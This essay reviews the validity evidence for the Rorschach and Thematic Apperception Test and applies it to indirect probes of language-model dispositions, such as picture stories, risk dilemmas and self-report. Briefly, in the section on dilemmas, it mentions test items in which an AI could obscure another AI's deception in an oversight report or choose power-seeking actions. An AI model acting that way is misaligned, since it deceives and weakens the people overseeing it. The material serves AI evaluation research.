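# What the validity record of projective tests teaches about indirect probes of AI dispositions

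## What are projective tests, and how are AI models probed in a similar way?

In a projective test, a psychologist shows a person something ambiguous, such as an inkblot or a picture of an unclear scene, and infers the person's dispositions from their free response. The two best known are the Rorschach Inkblot Test, which the Swiss psychiatrist Hermann Rorschach published in 1921, and the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), which Christiana Morgan and Henry Murray developed in the 1930s. Both became standard tools of clinical psychology. In the past few years, researchers have begun giving similar tasks to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, hoping to learn how a model tends to behave before it does any harm.

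In a Rorschach session, the examiner hands the person ten inkblot cards, one at a time, and asks what each blot looks like. Five cards are black and white, and five contain color. "A bat" is a common answer to the first card. The examiner then goes through the set again, asking where on the blot the person saw the thing and what made it look that way. The examiner scores what the person saw, which part of the blot they used, and whether color, shading or apparent movement played a role. In *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques*, a critical review from 2000, Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb count more than 100 characteristics that an examiner can score. Going through the cards takes about 45 minutes, and scoring and interpretation take another hour and a half to two hours.

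People taking the TAT tell stories about cards they are shown. Most of the 31 cards show people in an unclear situation, such as a young woman gripping the shoulders of a young man who seems to be pulling away, and one card is blank. The standard instructions, reproduced for students in Himelstein's *Thematic Apperception Test*, are to say what led up to the scene, what is happening, what the characters think and feel, and how it ends. Murray's *Uses of the Thematic Apperception Test*, a 1950 talk to psychiatrists, describes the routine at his own clinic. The patient looked at the picture for about 20 seconds, put it aside, named the main character and talked for about five minutes. Ten stories took an hour. Murray thought only a small part of this material came from the storyteller's own personality, and the interpreter had to find that part by looking, for instance, for themes that came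 up three or more times.

### The projective hypothesis

Both tests are based on the projective hypothesis, usually credited to a 1939 paper by Lawrence Frank. It holds that because an inkblot has no correct reading, the person has to supply the structure, and in doing so reveals something of their needs, conflicts and habits of mind. The interpreter then infers personality from the response.

"Projection" can mean two things here. Freud, writing in 1911, described it as a defense in which people unconsciously attribute their own unwelcome traits and impulses to others. Such a defense should make people less anxious or keep them from noticing the trait in themselves, but most laboratory studies found little sign of either effect, as Lilienfeld and colleagues report, citing a 1978 paper by David Holmes. The milder idea, "assimilative" projection, is that personality and experience influence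 how people interpret unclear things. For example, someone who has just lost a job may well see money worries in a picture of a man at a window. Hardly anyone disputes this idea, and it is the only starting premise most projective tests need.

Even if a story reveals something about the person telling it, an examiner still has to work out which part does, and then show that it is related to how the person behaves. Murray denied that the TAT mirrored overt behavior, and said that imagination and public conduct were "more apt to be related by contrast than by conformity." On that view, a violent story might come from a violent man or from an unusually gentle one. This ambiguity is acceptable to a therapist exploring a patient's fantasies, but not to anyone who wants to know what a person or a model will do.

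### The vocabulary of measurement

Psychologists use a set of terms to describe whether a test works. Suppose a shop asks cashier applicants to tell stories about pictures, and scores the stories for signs that they will steal.

| Term | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | A stable tendency to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation | Taking cash when nobody is watching |
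| Criterion | The outside fact or behavior that the score should predict | Cash missing from the cashier's till in the first year |
| Validity coefficient (r) | The correlation between score and criterion, from -1 to 1 | r = .30: people with worse scores tend to have more cash missing, with many exceptions |
| Reliability | How far a score stays the same across scorers, items or occasions | Two scorers give the same stories nearly the same marks |
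| Incremental validity | How much the test improves prediction beyond information already at hand | References alone predict missing cash at .30; references and stories together reach .31 |
| Norms | The distribution of scores in a reference population | A score of 12 looks alarming until the shop learns that the average applicant gets 11 |
| Base rate | How common the thing to be detected is in the population tested | 2 applicants in 100 steal |

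By the conventions Lilienfeld and colleagues use, a validity coefficient of .10 is small, .24 is medium and .37 is large. In standard test theory, a score's correlation with a criterion cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a reliability of .49 limits validity to .70. High reliability does not guarantee high validity. When Lilienfeld and two other colleagues scored TAT stories for how far ahead the storyteller looked, the scorers agreed perfectly, but the score correlated with almost nothing.

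Base rates cause the most trouble in practice. Suppose the shop's test catches 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 20% of honest people. A researcher checks it with a known-groups design, giving it to 100 known thieves and 100 honest cashiers. It flags 80 thieves and 20 honest people, so four in five flags are correct. The shop then gives the test to 1,000 applicants, of whom 20 will steal. With the same error rates, it flags 16 thieves and 196 honest people, so fewer than one in twelve flags are correct. The second calculation is the relevant one for the rare kinds of misconduct that worry AI developers.

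### From ambiguous pictures to observed behavior

Methods for assessing a model's dispositions differ in how directly they measure the behavior of interest, such as deceiving a supervisor.

In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) showed seven TAT cards to 15 models that accept images, then had other models score the resulting stories on a clinical scale that covers several traits, including how the characters handle aggression. Models can also produce stories without a picture. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that when a user repeatedly sent only the word "hi", Claude Mythos Preview would often write long serial tales with recurring animals and foreshadowed climaxes. In the system card, which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic remarks that the stories often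 touch on loneliness or a wish to be heard, much as a TAT interpreter might.

Hypothetical dilemmas come closer to the behavior of interest because they describe it in the question. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) introduced AIRiskDilemmas, a set of dilemmas written by a language model, each with two possible actions. One asks whether the model would obscure another AI's deception in an oversight report so that life-saving medical research could continue. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) scores models on 10,399 such dilemmas, in which each action is labeled with the values it favors and any of eight kinds of risky behavior it involves, such as deception or power-seeking. Among dilemmas that offer at least one risky action, the "misalignment score" is the percentage in which the model picks a risky one.

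A plain "what would you do?" question is closer still to the behavior being tested. It can be worded almost the same as a dilemma, but testers pool thousands of dilemma choices into a general tendency, whereas they take the answer to this question as a forecast of what the model would do in that situation. In a simulated task, the tester gives the model tools, files and a fictional employer, and watches whether it deceives anyone. The last method is observed deployment, where the work is real. Anthropic's staff noticed in daily use that Mythos Preview could be curt, even "shouty", when it assigned work to subagents, the AI agents it directs. I doubt that anyone would have guessed this from reading the animal stories.

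The first four of these (pictures, stories, dilemmas and "what would you do?" questions) are indirect probes, since the tester infers a disposition without seeing the behavior. In simulated tasks and deployment, the tester observes the behavior, even if the setting is staged. Self-report is a separate method. The model describes itself in general terms, usually on a rating scale, and the tester takes the description more or less at face value. Anthropic also used this method when it asked Mythos Preview whether it endorsed the document that sets out Claude's intended values. The model answered yes in all 25 samples, and each time pointed out that the question was circular because the document had shaped its training.

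### Why researchers look for an indirect route

One worry about self-report is that a model may have seen the questionnaire, and even its scoring key, in its training data. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) blanked out the key word in items from four well-known questionnaires and asked 21 models to restore it. The models succeeded 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time. When told to aim for a particular score, GPT-5 missed by an average of 0.10 points, while random answers would miss by at least 1.7.

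Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The models were also very good at matching items to the traits those items measure, but anyone who reads English can tell that an item about being talkative concerns extraversion. When the models had to reproduce an item from its number alone, their versions were on average no closer to the original than a short definition of the trait would be. A model's ability to produce a target score on request also doesn't show that it does so unasked.

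The other worry is that models give socially desirable answers. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that answers to personality questions moved toward the desirable end when a prompt contained more questions, and that announcing a personality survey had about the same effect as asking five questions at once. *When AI Takes the Couch* (Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues, 2025) reports a starker case, in which one ChatGPT configuration, playing a therapy client, scored the maximum of 80 on a worry questionnaire when given the items one at a time and the minimum of 16 when given them all at once.

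Indirect prompts seem to get around some of this. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites work in which models avoided reporting less respectable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but revealed them in response to indirect, contextual prompts. Murray made much the same case for the TAT in 1943. Macmillan's textbook page *The Thematic Apperception Test* quotes him as saying that storytellers will say things about an invented character that they would be "reluctant to confess in response to a direct question."

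But the faults of questionnaires don't show that inkblots work, and a better questionnaire may be an easier fix. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) made nine models choose between statements matched for desirability. This substantially reduced the bias toward desirable answers and mostly preserved the personality profiles the models were told to play. Contamination can affect projective tests too. *AI Through the Human Lens* (Kundu and Goswami, 2025) chose the TAT partly because its pictures are hard to find online, but psychologists have been writing about those pictures for some eighty years. *GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used newly made blots and scenes to avoid contamination.

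### Where the comparison is loose

A hypothetical question is much less ambiguous than an inkblot. An AIRiskDilemmas item spells out the situation and both actions, so the model only has to interpret which consideration should take priority. Human tests also vary in ambiguity. "I often have headaches", a typical questionnaire item, leaves open what "often" means, while in the discredited Szondi test, which psychologists class as projective, people only picked the ones they liked best from a set of photographs of psychiatric patients. Dilemmas belong toward the structured end of that range. The Rorschach's record therefore bears most directly on picture and story probes, and on dilemmas mainly through questions that apply to any test, such as whether the score predicts a criterion.

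The other big difference is that a model can take the same test thousands of times, starting afresh in each new conversation, while a person can see an inkblot for the first time only once. Dzega and colleagues collected 63 stories from each model, three for each combination of seven pictures and three wordings of the instructions. Anthropic ran 200 conversations per model between two copies of that model. With samples like these, a tester can measure how much a score varies by chance or with wording, which psychologists could rarely do for a single patient.

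However, the extra stories do not add respondents. If 15 models each write 63 stories, a study has 945 stories but only 15 cases for testing whether models that write more aggressive stories also behave more aggressively. With 15 cases, a correlation must reach about .51 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, well above the .37 that counts as large in the human literature.

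## Did the Rorschach measure what it claimed to measure?

A small group of Rorschach scores did. Scores for disordered thinking and inaccurate perception track serious mental illness fairly well, and even the test's harshest critics now accept them. Many other scores, which examiners read as signs of traits such as narcissism or low self-esteem, have little or no evidence to support them. Psychologists argued for more than sixty years before they could tell the valid scores from the others, and the faults they found could appear in any test that infers dispositions from free responses.

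Critics in the 1950s and 1960s complained that the Rorschach had no standard procedure, no adequate norms and little evidence of reliability or validity. Five systems for giving and scoring it competed in the United States. The psychologist Arthur Jensen wrote in 1965 that one could measure progress in clinical psychology by "the speed and thoroughness with which it gets over the Rorschach." Some supporters replied that the critics had mistaken its purpose. Acklin and McDowell, in *Statistical Power in Rorschach Research*, quote one who called it "a clinical technique, not a psychometric method" in 1953. But examiners were using it to diagnose people, so they still needed evidence that the diagnoses were accurate.

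In 1974, John Exner gave the critics a better answer with his Comprehensive System, which replaced the five rival systems with one set of rules and added norms for adults and children. In successive editions, he reported hundreds of supportive studies. The system dominated teaching and practice from the 1980s into the 1990s, by Viglione and Meyer's account, and spread to at least 14 other countries. In a 1995 survey, 43% of clinical psychologists said they gave the Rorschach "frequently" or "always."

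Most of the supportive studies came from Exner's own organization, Rorschach Workshops, which had left the large majority unpublished. In 1996 Wood, Nezworski and Stejskal reopened the dispute in *The Comprehensive System for the Rorschach*, arguing that nobody had adequately shown that scorers agreed on most of the scores, and that several important scores were of doubtful validity. Critics who asked for the unpublished manuscripts learned that Rorschach Workshops did not have them in a form it could release. By 1999 one of the critics, Howard Garb, was calling for a moratorium on using the test in clinics and courts. Mihura, Bombel and colleagues, who were friendlier to the test, later checked the validity findings in Exner's manual. In *Why We Need a Formal Systematic Approach to Validating Psychological Tests*, they documented discrepancies between the manual's data and the sources it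 cited.

### Faulty norms and talkative test-takers

Until 1999, both critics and defenders of Exner's Rorschach system regarded its norms as one of its achievements. That year, Shaffer, Erdberg and Haroian published results from 123 Californian adults who were not psychiatric patients. About one in six scored in the pathological range on Exner's Schizophrenia Index. Fewer than one adult in a hundred has schizophrenia, so nearly all of these 20 or so people must have been false alarms. The study also found that 29% gave at least one "reflection" response, such as an animal and its mirror image in water, which Exner considered a rare sign of narcissism. According to the norms, ordinary adults see a conventional, well-fitting object in 79% of their responses, but the Californians did so in only 51%.

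Because a single sample from California might have been unrepresentative, Wood and three colleagues pooled 32 other studies of nonpatient adults. Judged against Exner's norms, these participants also looked strikingly disturbed. Lilienfeld and two colleagues, all of whom had worked on that analysis, wrote in 2000 that nobody had offered a plausible explanation for the error. The studies behind the norms might have contained an explanation, but they were unpublished.

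A score with bad norms can still be useful. A thermometer that reads two degrees high still ranks patients correctly, but a doctor who uses the usual fever cutoff will find fevers in healthy people. Similarly, a focused review in 2000 found that the Schizophrenia Index effectively separated psychotic from nonpsychotic patients. But an examiner who applied the published cutoff to ordinary adults would have wrongly flagged many of them.

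The number of answers people gave caused a different kind of error. Under Exner's rules, they could give as many as they liked, within wide limits. Someone who gives 28 answers has twice as many chances to mention a weapon or a corpse as someone who gives 14. In a 1993 study of psychiatric patients, Gregory Meyer, who later helped redesign the test, found that the number of answers correlated with several of Exner's indexes, from .25 for an index of suicide risk to .60 for one of hypervigilance. He had earlier estimated that it accounted for about 70% of the variation that Rorschach scores have in common. More intelligent people also tend to give more answers, so they can look more disturbed for that reason alone.

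A remedy had existed since 1961, when Wayne Holtzman and colleagues published an inkblot test with 45 cards and exactly one answer per card. Lilienfeld and colleagues praise its research base but report that clinicians largely ignored the test. Bill Kinder, who went on to edit the *Journal of Personality Assessment*, wrote in 1992 that limiting responses on the Rorschach would require new norms and new validity data, with "very little to gain and a great deal to lose." A tester who counts hostile acts in language models' stories faces the same confound whenever one model writes longer stories than another.

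### What an average of .30 conceals

By the end of the 1990s, several teams had pooled the published validity studies, and most found a mean correlation of about .30, give or take .05. That is respectable for a personality test, and critics conceded that at least some scores must have moderate validity.

Researchers had more trouble settling how the Rorschach compared with other tests, usually the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire. *The Validity of the Rorschach and the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory* (Garb, Florio and Grove, 1998) reanalyzed the most widely cited of these pooled analyses. Among studies that tested a predicted relationship, the MMPI explained 23% to 30% of the variance (correlations of roughly .48 to .55) and the Rorschach explained 8% to 13% (roughly .28 to .36). Other analyses found a smaller gap, sometimes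 too small to be statistically significant.

Examiners interpret individual scores, though, not the average. If a third of the scores correlated with their criteria at .60 and the rest at .15, the mean would still be .30, and an examiner couldn't tell from it which scores to trust. Averaging could "conceal more than it reveals," as Irving Weiner, one of the test's leading defenders, warned in 1996.

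Lilienfeld and colleagues therefore judged scores one by one. They counted a score as empirically supported only if several rigorous studies by independent research groups had found it consistently related to a specific symptom, disorder, behavior or trait. Requiring independent groups guards against a laboratory repeating its own mistake and counting the result as a replication.

Four Rorschach scores did well in focused reviews. Two of them, the Thought Disorder Index and the Schizophrenia Index, concern disordered thinking. A third predicts how patients will fare in treatment, and the fourth is related to dependent behavior. Only the Schizophrenia Index belonged to Exner's system. Independent researchers usually found no significant relationship between Exner's Depression Index and diagnoses of depression, and many failed to reproduce the signs of psychopathy that two Rorschach researchers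 had proposed. Meyer expected on theoretical grounds that responses involving damage, shading and moving objects would form a common factor of negative emotion, but they didn't. Lilienfeld and colleagues concluded that a small number of Rorschach and TAT scores had support but the substantial majority did not.

Publication bias probably inflated even the favorable results. The pooled analyses covered only published studies, and researchers tend not to publish disappointing results. To estimate the bias, Lilienfeld and colleagues compared published and unpublished studies that used the Rorschach, the TAT or human figure drawings to detect child sexual abuse. The average difference between abused and other children was 0.51 standard deviations in published studies, roughly double the 0.24 in unpublished ones. With groups of equal size, those differences correspond to correlations of about .25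 and .12. Almost no individual finding held up across independent teams. The size of the bias could differ for topics other than child sexual abuse.

### The score-by-score review of 2013

Exner died in 2006, and about two years later his heirs decided not to develop the Comprehensive System further. Four members of Exner's research council and a forensic psychologist published a replacement in 2011, the Rorschach Performance Assessment System (R-PAS). *Introduction to R-PAS* (Mihura and Meyer, 2018) describes how it deals with the old complaints. The examiner asks for two or three responses to each card, prompts for another if the person gives only one, and takes the card back after four. People now usually give a total of 23 or 24 responses. A computer program compares the scores with new norms, which make ordinary people look less disturbed than Exner's did.

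Several of the same researchers were also reviewing the evidence for the 65 main scores in Exner's system. *The validity of individual Rorschach variables* (Mihura, Meyer and colleagues, 2013) found that the scores had a mean correlation of .27 with external criteria, such as diagnoses and observers' ratings, and .08 with what people reported about themselves. The paper graded each score on the external criteria alone.

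| Support | Correlation with external criteria | Number of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At least .33, and able to withstand more than 50 unseen null results | 13 |
| Good | At least .21, and able to withstand 10 or more | 17 |
| Modest | At least .21 but less robust, or .15 to .20 and robust | 10 |
| Little or none | Below .15, fragile or not statistically significant | 13 |
| Untested | No relevant studies | 12 |

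Of the 65 scores, 30 had good or excellent support, while 25 had little or no support or no relevant research. "Excellent" is relative to other psychological tests, since a correlation of .33 explains only about a tenth of the variation in the criterion. The strongest scores mostly concerned perception and thinking. Very rare responses and some newer scales did worst, including the Egocentricity Index, which Exner had linked to self-focus and self-esteem. The authors acknowledged that their results were less positive than the test manual's.

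Mihura and Meyer earn royalties from the R-PAS manual, so the critics' reaction is more informative than usual. In *A second look at the validity of widely used Rorschach indices* (2015), Wood, Garb and colleagues found "compelling evidence" that four groups of cognitive scores were related to cognitive ability, cognitive impairment and thought disorder. They called these groups the "cognitive quartet," endorsed them for some applied and research uses, and withdrew the call for a general moratorium.

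Wood and colleagues suspected publication bias in the results for four other scores. When they added unpublished dissertations to the data, the correlations were significantly lower. Mihura, Meyer and colleagues (2015) replied in *Standards, accuracy, and questions of bias in Rorschach meta-analyses* that the reanalysis contained data errors and left out studies. They also pointed out that the critics had not reported how well their own coders agreed, a check the critics had long demanded of Rorschach researchers. They argued that many of the dissertations were poor studies and that other analyses had found no publication bias. Poor studies can produce weak correlations, but leaving out dissertations also removes much of the evidence that could reveal selective publication. After the exchange, the four scores were still in dispute, but the cognitive scores remained well supported.

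### Samples of behavior and signs of a hidden trait

If a man says that a patch of ink must be a queen because it is at the top of the card, the examiner has directly observed illogical reasoning. R-PAS has codes for illogical reasoning, implausible combinations of objects, and speech that fails to get its meaning across, all of which are part of what psychiatrists call thought disorder. The response is therefore a sample of the behavior that the score describes, and the examiner needn't assume that the man has projected anything onto the blot.

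The other successful cognitive scores work similarly. Whether the object a person names fits the blot's shape is a small sample of how accurately they perceive things. Combining several parts of a blot into one coherent scene takes some of the same mental effort as other complex thinking.

A sign, by contrast, points to something that the examiner does not observe. In R-PAS, the response "fried shrimp on a plate" adds to a score for dependent needs. Seeing a lamp in the white space between areas of ink adds to a score for striving for independence, creative perspective-taking or oppositional tendencies. Mentioning shrimp is not itself dependent behavior, so only research can establish the connection, and every sign has to be tested separately. Research has supported the dependency score, which is one of the four that did well in the reviews before 2000, but has found no consistent relationship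 between reflection responses and narcissism. Some signs are defined too loosely for research to disprove them. According to Mihura and Meyer's guide, turning the card around may be linked to curiosity, flexibility, compulsivity, hostility, anxiety, authoritarianism or suspiciousness, depending on how the person does it.

The same distinction came up when Weiner objected that the MMPI agreed with psychiatric diagnoses only because both relied on what patients said about themselves. Lilienfeld and colleagues answered that the Schizophrenia Index and a diagnosis of schizophrenia also share a source, since both may draw on the patient's disordered speech. They considered this a legitimate reason for the two to agree. The shared source also suggests that a good interviewer could pick up some of the same information without the cards.

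Violent imagery in Rorschach responses can be read as a sample of what a person thinks about, or as a sign that they are likely to attack somebody. Mihura and Meyer take the first reading when they say that someone who regularly sees weapons and predators has such themes on their mind, which hardly goes beyond describing the answers. On the second reading, a series of literature reviews by the psychologist Frank found no well-demonstrated relationship between the content of Rorschach responses and aggressive behavior. The same distinction applies to language models. An incoherent story is a sample of incoherent writing, but a story about a theft is a sample of crime fiction and at most a possible sign that the model would steal.

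### The case for the defense

Defenders of the Rorschach now reject the word "projective". *Clarifying Sound and Suspect Use of the Rorschach in Forensic Mental Health* (de Ruiter, Giromini and colleagues, 2023) describes the test as a performance task, in which the examiner watches how a person solves a problem that has no obvious right answer. The paper compares it to the Strange Situation, in which a psychologist observes how a young child behaves when a stranger enters the room and when the mother returns. It also points out that Hermann Rorschach deliberately refined each card so that it contained at least one recognizable object, along with features that contradicted or complicated it. Many people see one or more of about 250 common objects, which gives examiners a baseline for judging how conventional someone's perceptions are.

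This account explains the cognitive scores convincingly without Freud's theory of projection. It is less helpful for the lamp and shrimp answers, because examiners observe the answers but only infer the traits.

Defenders also explain the low correlation with self-report by arguing that questionnaires record what people know and are willing to say about themselves, while the Rorschach may pick up habits of mind they aren't aware of. If so, disagreement between the two is a reason to use both. Grønnerød (2021), in *Hvorfor mister fagfolk gangsynet i møte med Rorschach-metoden?*, gives the example of a person who reports being in good spirits but shows depressive features on the inkblots. The argument works for scores that also predict something outside the test, as many did in the 2013 review. For other scores, defenders could use it to excuse any failure. Lilienfeld and colleagues note that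 researchers ran hundreds of studies expecting Exner's scores to agree with diagnoses and questionnaires, and that only afterwards did some defenders decide agreement was unimportant. Depression is also an awkward example because Exner's Depression Index matched diagnoses so poorly.

Defenders also complain that critics hold the Rorschach to a stricter standard than other tests. In *Status of the Rorschach* (2005), an official defense of the test, the Society for Personality Assessment wrote that the recent scrutiny was more intensive than any other personality test had received. Meyer, in *On the Science of Rorschach Research*, accused Wood and several co-authors of attributing to researchers claims they had never made, and of misreporting Meyer's own data on whether the Rorschach improved on the MMPI. According to Mihura, Bombel and colleagues, Rorschach scales now have more published,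 supportive meta-analyses than those of any other psychological test. De Ruiter and colleagues add that the average validity of Rorschach scales is similar to that of the MMPI's scales.

Much of this complaint is fair. Few tests have had a review as thorough as the 2013 one, and some might do badly if they did. But the lack of scrutiny of other tests doesn't validate the 25 Rorschach scores that have little or no support, and an examiner who relies on one of those scores is still guessing.

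### The test in 2025 and 2026

Grønnerød, who leads the Norwegian Rorschach Association and belongs to the R-PAS research group, wrote in 2021 that the Rorschach was used less than ever, although its scientific standing had never been so solid. Some senior Norwegian psychologists had forbidden their staff to use it. In the United States, 63% of accredited doctoral programs in psychology still taught the Rorschach in 2015, and more of them taught Exner's system than R-PAS. The R-PAS organization still trains examiners and scheduled its third annual conference for July 2026 in Washington.

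De Ruiter and colleagues expect judges to admit R-PAS results when a competent examiner picks well-supported scores that bear on the legal question. They were responding to a 2022 article by Areh and others, which concluded that psychologists should not use the Rorschach in legal settings. Both sides agree that an expert misused the test in a European case involving Hungary's immigration office, decided in 2018.

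Critics have since turned to the theory behind the test. In *A social and cognitive psychological perspective on the assumptions underlying the Rorschach*, Areh, Verkampt and colleagues (2026) compare the test's assumptions with current research in social and cognitive psychology. They find support for some assumptions but not most, and warn that the test, still frequently used in clinics and courts, may lead to wrong decisions. Their criticism is most serious when a response is read as a sign of a trait, because that reading relies on the theory to connect the two. But a thought-disorder score can predict a diagnosis even if the theory of projection is wrong.

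Current research concentrates on the scores that survived. In *Eye Movements During Pareidolia* (2025), R-PAS scores for thinking and perception problems correlated with several measures of eye movement but had few significant correlations with self-reported symptoms. According to the University of Toledo's *Rorschach Performance Assessment System (R-PAS)* page, Mihura and Meyer are working on a short form of the Rorschach that assesses only psychosis.

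## Did the stories people told predict what they did?

The Thematic Apperception Test is the closest human precedent for inferring a language model's dispositions from its fiction. Clinicians who read the stories by intuition had a few successes, most of which nobody has replicated. Ambition scores that researchers assigned by fixed rules weakly predicted real-world achievement, with an average correlation of about .2.

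Most clinicians interpret the stories by intuition. Lilienfeld and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 100 North American psychologists working in juvenile and family courts, of whom only 3% used any standardized scoring system. Murray recommended about 20 cards over two sessions, but most examiners give between 5 and 12 in one session, and they choose different cards.

Clinical guides leave much of the interpretation to the examiner. Himelstein, in *TAT Interpretation*, notes that storytellers usually identify with a character of their own gender. If they don't, they may have gender identity issues, or they may feel vulnerable and want to keep the subject at a distance, and the examiner can't determine which from the story alone.

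Intuitive readings also tend to find illness where there is none. In a 1959 study by Little and Shneidman, psychologists rated how maladjusted normal people were on a scale from 1 to 9. Their average rating was 1.6 when they read a case history, 3.3 when they read MMPI results and 4.8 when they read TAT stories.

The results for aggression are especially discouraging. A 1954 study of 29 delinquent boys found that those who told more aggressive stories also behaved more aggressively, but two later studies failed to reproduce the finding. Detailed scoring rules did not solve the problem. A 1999 study of 58 patients used a scheme that rates TAT stories on moral standards and aggression, among other things. People with antisocial personality disorder, which typically involves aggression and a weak conscience, did not score significantly lower than other patients on moral standards, and their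 aggression scores did not stand out either. The scheme did better with borderline personality disorder, and independent teams replicated those results.

### How researchers score a story for ambition

In 1953, the psychologist David McClelland and three colleagues published a scoring system for the "need for achievement." They used an experiment, rather than psychoanalytic theory, to decide which features of a story to count. They told one group of young men that a set of tests would reveal their intelligence and leadership ability, told them how well or badly they had done, and had them write stories about pictures. Another group wrote stories under neutral conditions. The scoring system counted the features that appeared more often in the first group's stories.

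McClelland reasoned that people who write this way without any prompting must have a chronically strong need to achieve (Schultheiss, Rösch and colleagues, 2010, *Implicit motives*). The experiment shows only that the scores reflect a temporary state. Only studies of later behavior can show that they also reflect a lasting disposition.

Researchers now usually call the method the Picture Story Exercise, because many of the pictures are not from Murray's set. People typically see four to eight pictures for 10 to 15 seconds each and write for about five minutes on each one. In the scoring procedure described in *Measuring implicit motives* (Schultheiss and Pang, 2007), the scorer first looks for "achievement imagery", meaning competition with a standard of excellence. A story gets one point for this imagery and another for each of several further features, but it gets no points if the imagery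 is missing.

Suppose a picture shows a schoolboy at a desk with a book, and somebody writes: "Tom has a scholarship exam on Friday. He wants to come first. He has worked through old papers every night, but he still can't do the geometry. His teacher stays late to help him. On Friday he comes first and is overjoyed."

| Feature | In Tom's story | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement imagery | He competes for a scholarship | 1 |
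| Stated need | He wants to come first | 1 |
| Action toward the goal | He works through old papers | 1 |
| Anticipation of success or failure | None | 0 |
| Obstacle | He can't do the geometry | 1 |
| Help from others | His teacher stays late | 1 |
| Feelings about the result | He is overjoyed | 1 |
| Achievement as the central plot | The whole story is about the exam | 1 |

This story scores 7. A story in which the boy daydreams about meeting friends after school scores 0 for achievement, though it might score for the need for affiliation, which has its own rules. A person's total is the sum of their scores on all the pictures. Researchers have built similar systems for the need for power, which they define as a concern with having an impact on others.

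### McClelland's two kinds of motive

McClelland noticed early on that story scores hardly agreed with what people said about their own ambition. In *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?* (1989), McClelland, Koestner and Weinberger argued that stories reveal implicit motives, which are needs people are not aware of, while questionnaires reveal self-attributed motives, which are the needs people believe they have.

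According to the theory, implicit motives drive what people do spontaneously over the long run, which McClelland called operant behavior. Self-attributed motives drive respondent behavior, which is what people do when a situation makes clear what is expected. A shopkeeper with a strong implicit need to achieve might spend twenty years improving the business because each improvement is satisfying. A student who merely values ambition might work hardest when a teacher announces that an exercise measures ability.

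This leads to a prediction that researchers can check. Stories should be better than questionnaires at predicting outcomes such as income and career success, and questionnaires should be better at predicting performance on structured tasks. Spangler tested it in 1992 by pooling 105 studies of achievement motivation. Lilienfeld and colleagues report the average correlations:

| | Spontaneous outcomes, such as income and occupational success | Structured outcomes, such as school performance and measured intelligence |
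|---|---|---|
| Scored stories | .22 | .19 |
| Questionnaires | .13 | .15 |

Only the first half of the prediction held up, because stories had a small but statistically significant advantage for both kinds of outcome. Spangler also found that the effect of the implicit motive depended on the challenge in the task itself, as the theory predicts, but did not find that the effect of self-attributed motives depended on social pressure.

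All four correlations are low. If scores and career success both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .22 means that about 57 in 100 people with above-average story scores will have above-average careers, compared with 50 by chance. A 2004 meta-analysis by Collins, Hanges and Locke, cited in Macmillan's textbook page *Achievement Needs*, also found a positive correlation between story scores and performance. Scores for other needs have had some success too. Need for power was associated with managers' success at AT&T 8 and 16 years after they were hired. In a study that beeped people at random times of day, those with a higher need for affiliation were more often talking to somebody.

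Schultheiss has since revised the distinction between the two kinds of behavior, proposing that story scores predict how people perform and react, while questionnaires predict what they consciously judge and decide. Schultheiss and Pang cite a 1989 study in which story scores predicted how well people did on a math task but not whether they chose to lead a group. In a 2002 study, people with high story scores did better on a task that required sustained attention, but were no more likely to continue when given the choice.

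Schultheiss's revision changes which measure should predict some behavior. Under McClelland's theory, questionnaires should best predict performance on structured tasks, and Lilienfeld and colleagues give anagrams as an example. Yet one study that Schultheiss and Pang cite in support of the revision found that story scores predicted performance on scrambled words. The revision may be correct, but these results can't confirm it because they were already known when Schultheiss proposed it. If it is correct, stories are a poor way to predict misconduct that involves a deliberate choice.

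### Two motives or one failed measure?

In Spangler's analysis, stories and questionnaires correlated at only .09. McClelland expected them to disagree, because people can't report needs they are unaware of. Critics had a simpler explanation, that the stories did not measure achievement motivation. Fineman reviewed the many story and questionnaire measures of the achievement motive in 1977 and found that they agreed very poorly.

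The low agreement is well established. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, pooled 56 samples with 6,151 people and found a correlation of .13 after correcting for measurement error. It was .14 for achievement, .12 for affiliation and .04 for power. Results varied widely, from -.21 in one sample to .61 in another. They consider a correlation of around .10 low enough to treat the two systems as independent in practice. Thrash and Elliot (2002) had questioned this emphasis on independence, noting that even Spangler's small correlation was statistically significant.

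Noise in the stories can't by itself explain why the two methods disagree so much. Köllner and Schultheiss corrected for noise using the agreement between scorers, which averaged .86. That figure overstates the stories' reliability, because two scorers can agree perfectly about a story even if its writer would never write it again. But even if the reliability were only .35, correcting for it would raise the correlation from about .10 to about .19.

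Stories and questionnaires probably measure mostly different things, but this doesn't show that stories measure a motive, since even shoe size would fail to correlate with an ambition questionnaire. The case for an implicit motive has to come from what the stories predict, and the best evidence may be from experiments on the need for power. Schultheiss, Rösch and colleagues describe studies in which researchers rigged contests between pairs of people. Among men whose stories showed a high need for power, testosterone rose in the winners and fell in the losers. People with a high need for power also learned a hidden sequence in the task better if they won and worse if they lost, while people with a low need showed neither effect. A general talent for writing stories seems unlikely to produce this pattern. However, much of the work comes from Schultheiss's own collaborators, who failed to replicate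 their earlier finding that a romantic film raises progesterone.

Schultheiss (2007), in *A Memory-Systems Approach to the Classification of Personality Tests*, suggests how people could have two separate motives with the same name. They answer questionnaires from conscious memory, which may include what parents and teachers wanted them to be, while their stories may draw on emotional associations and habits, which depend on partly separate brain systems. A good test of this plausible explanation would be whether different measures of implicit motives agree with one another. As late as 2015, Schüler, Brandstätter and colleagues wrote in *Testing the convergent and discriminant validity of three implicit motive measures* that little was known about whether they did.

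### Walter Mitty and the inhibited aggressor

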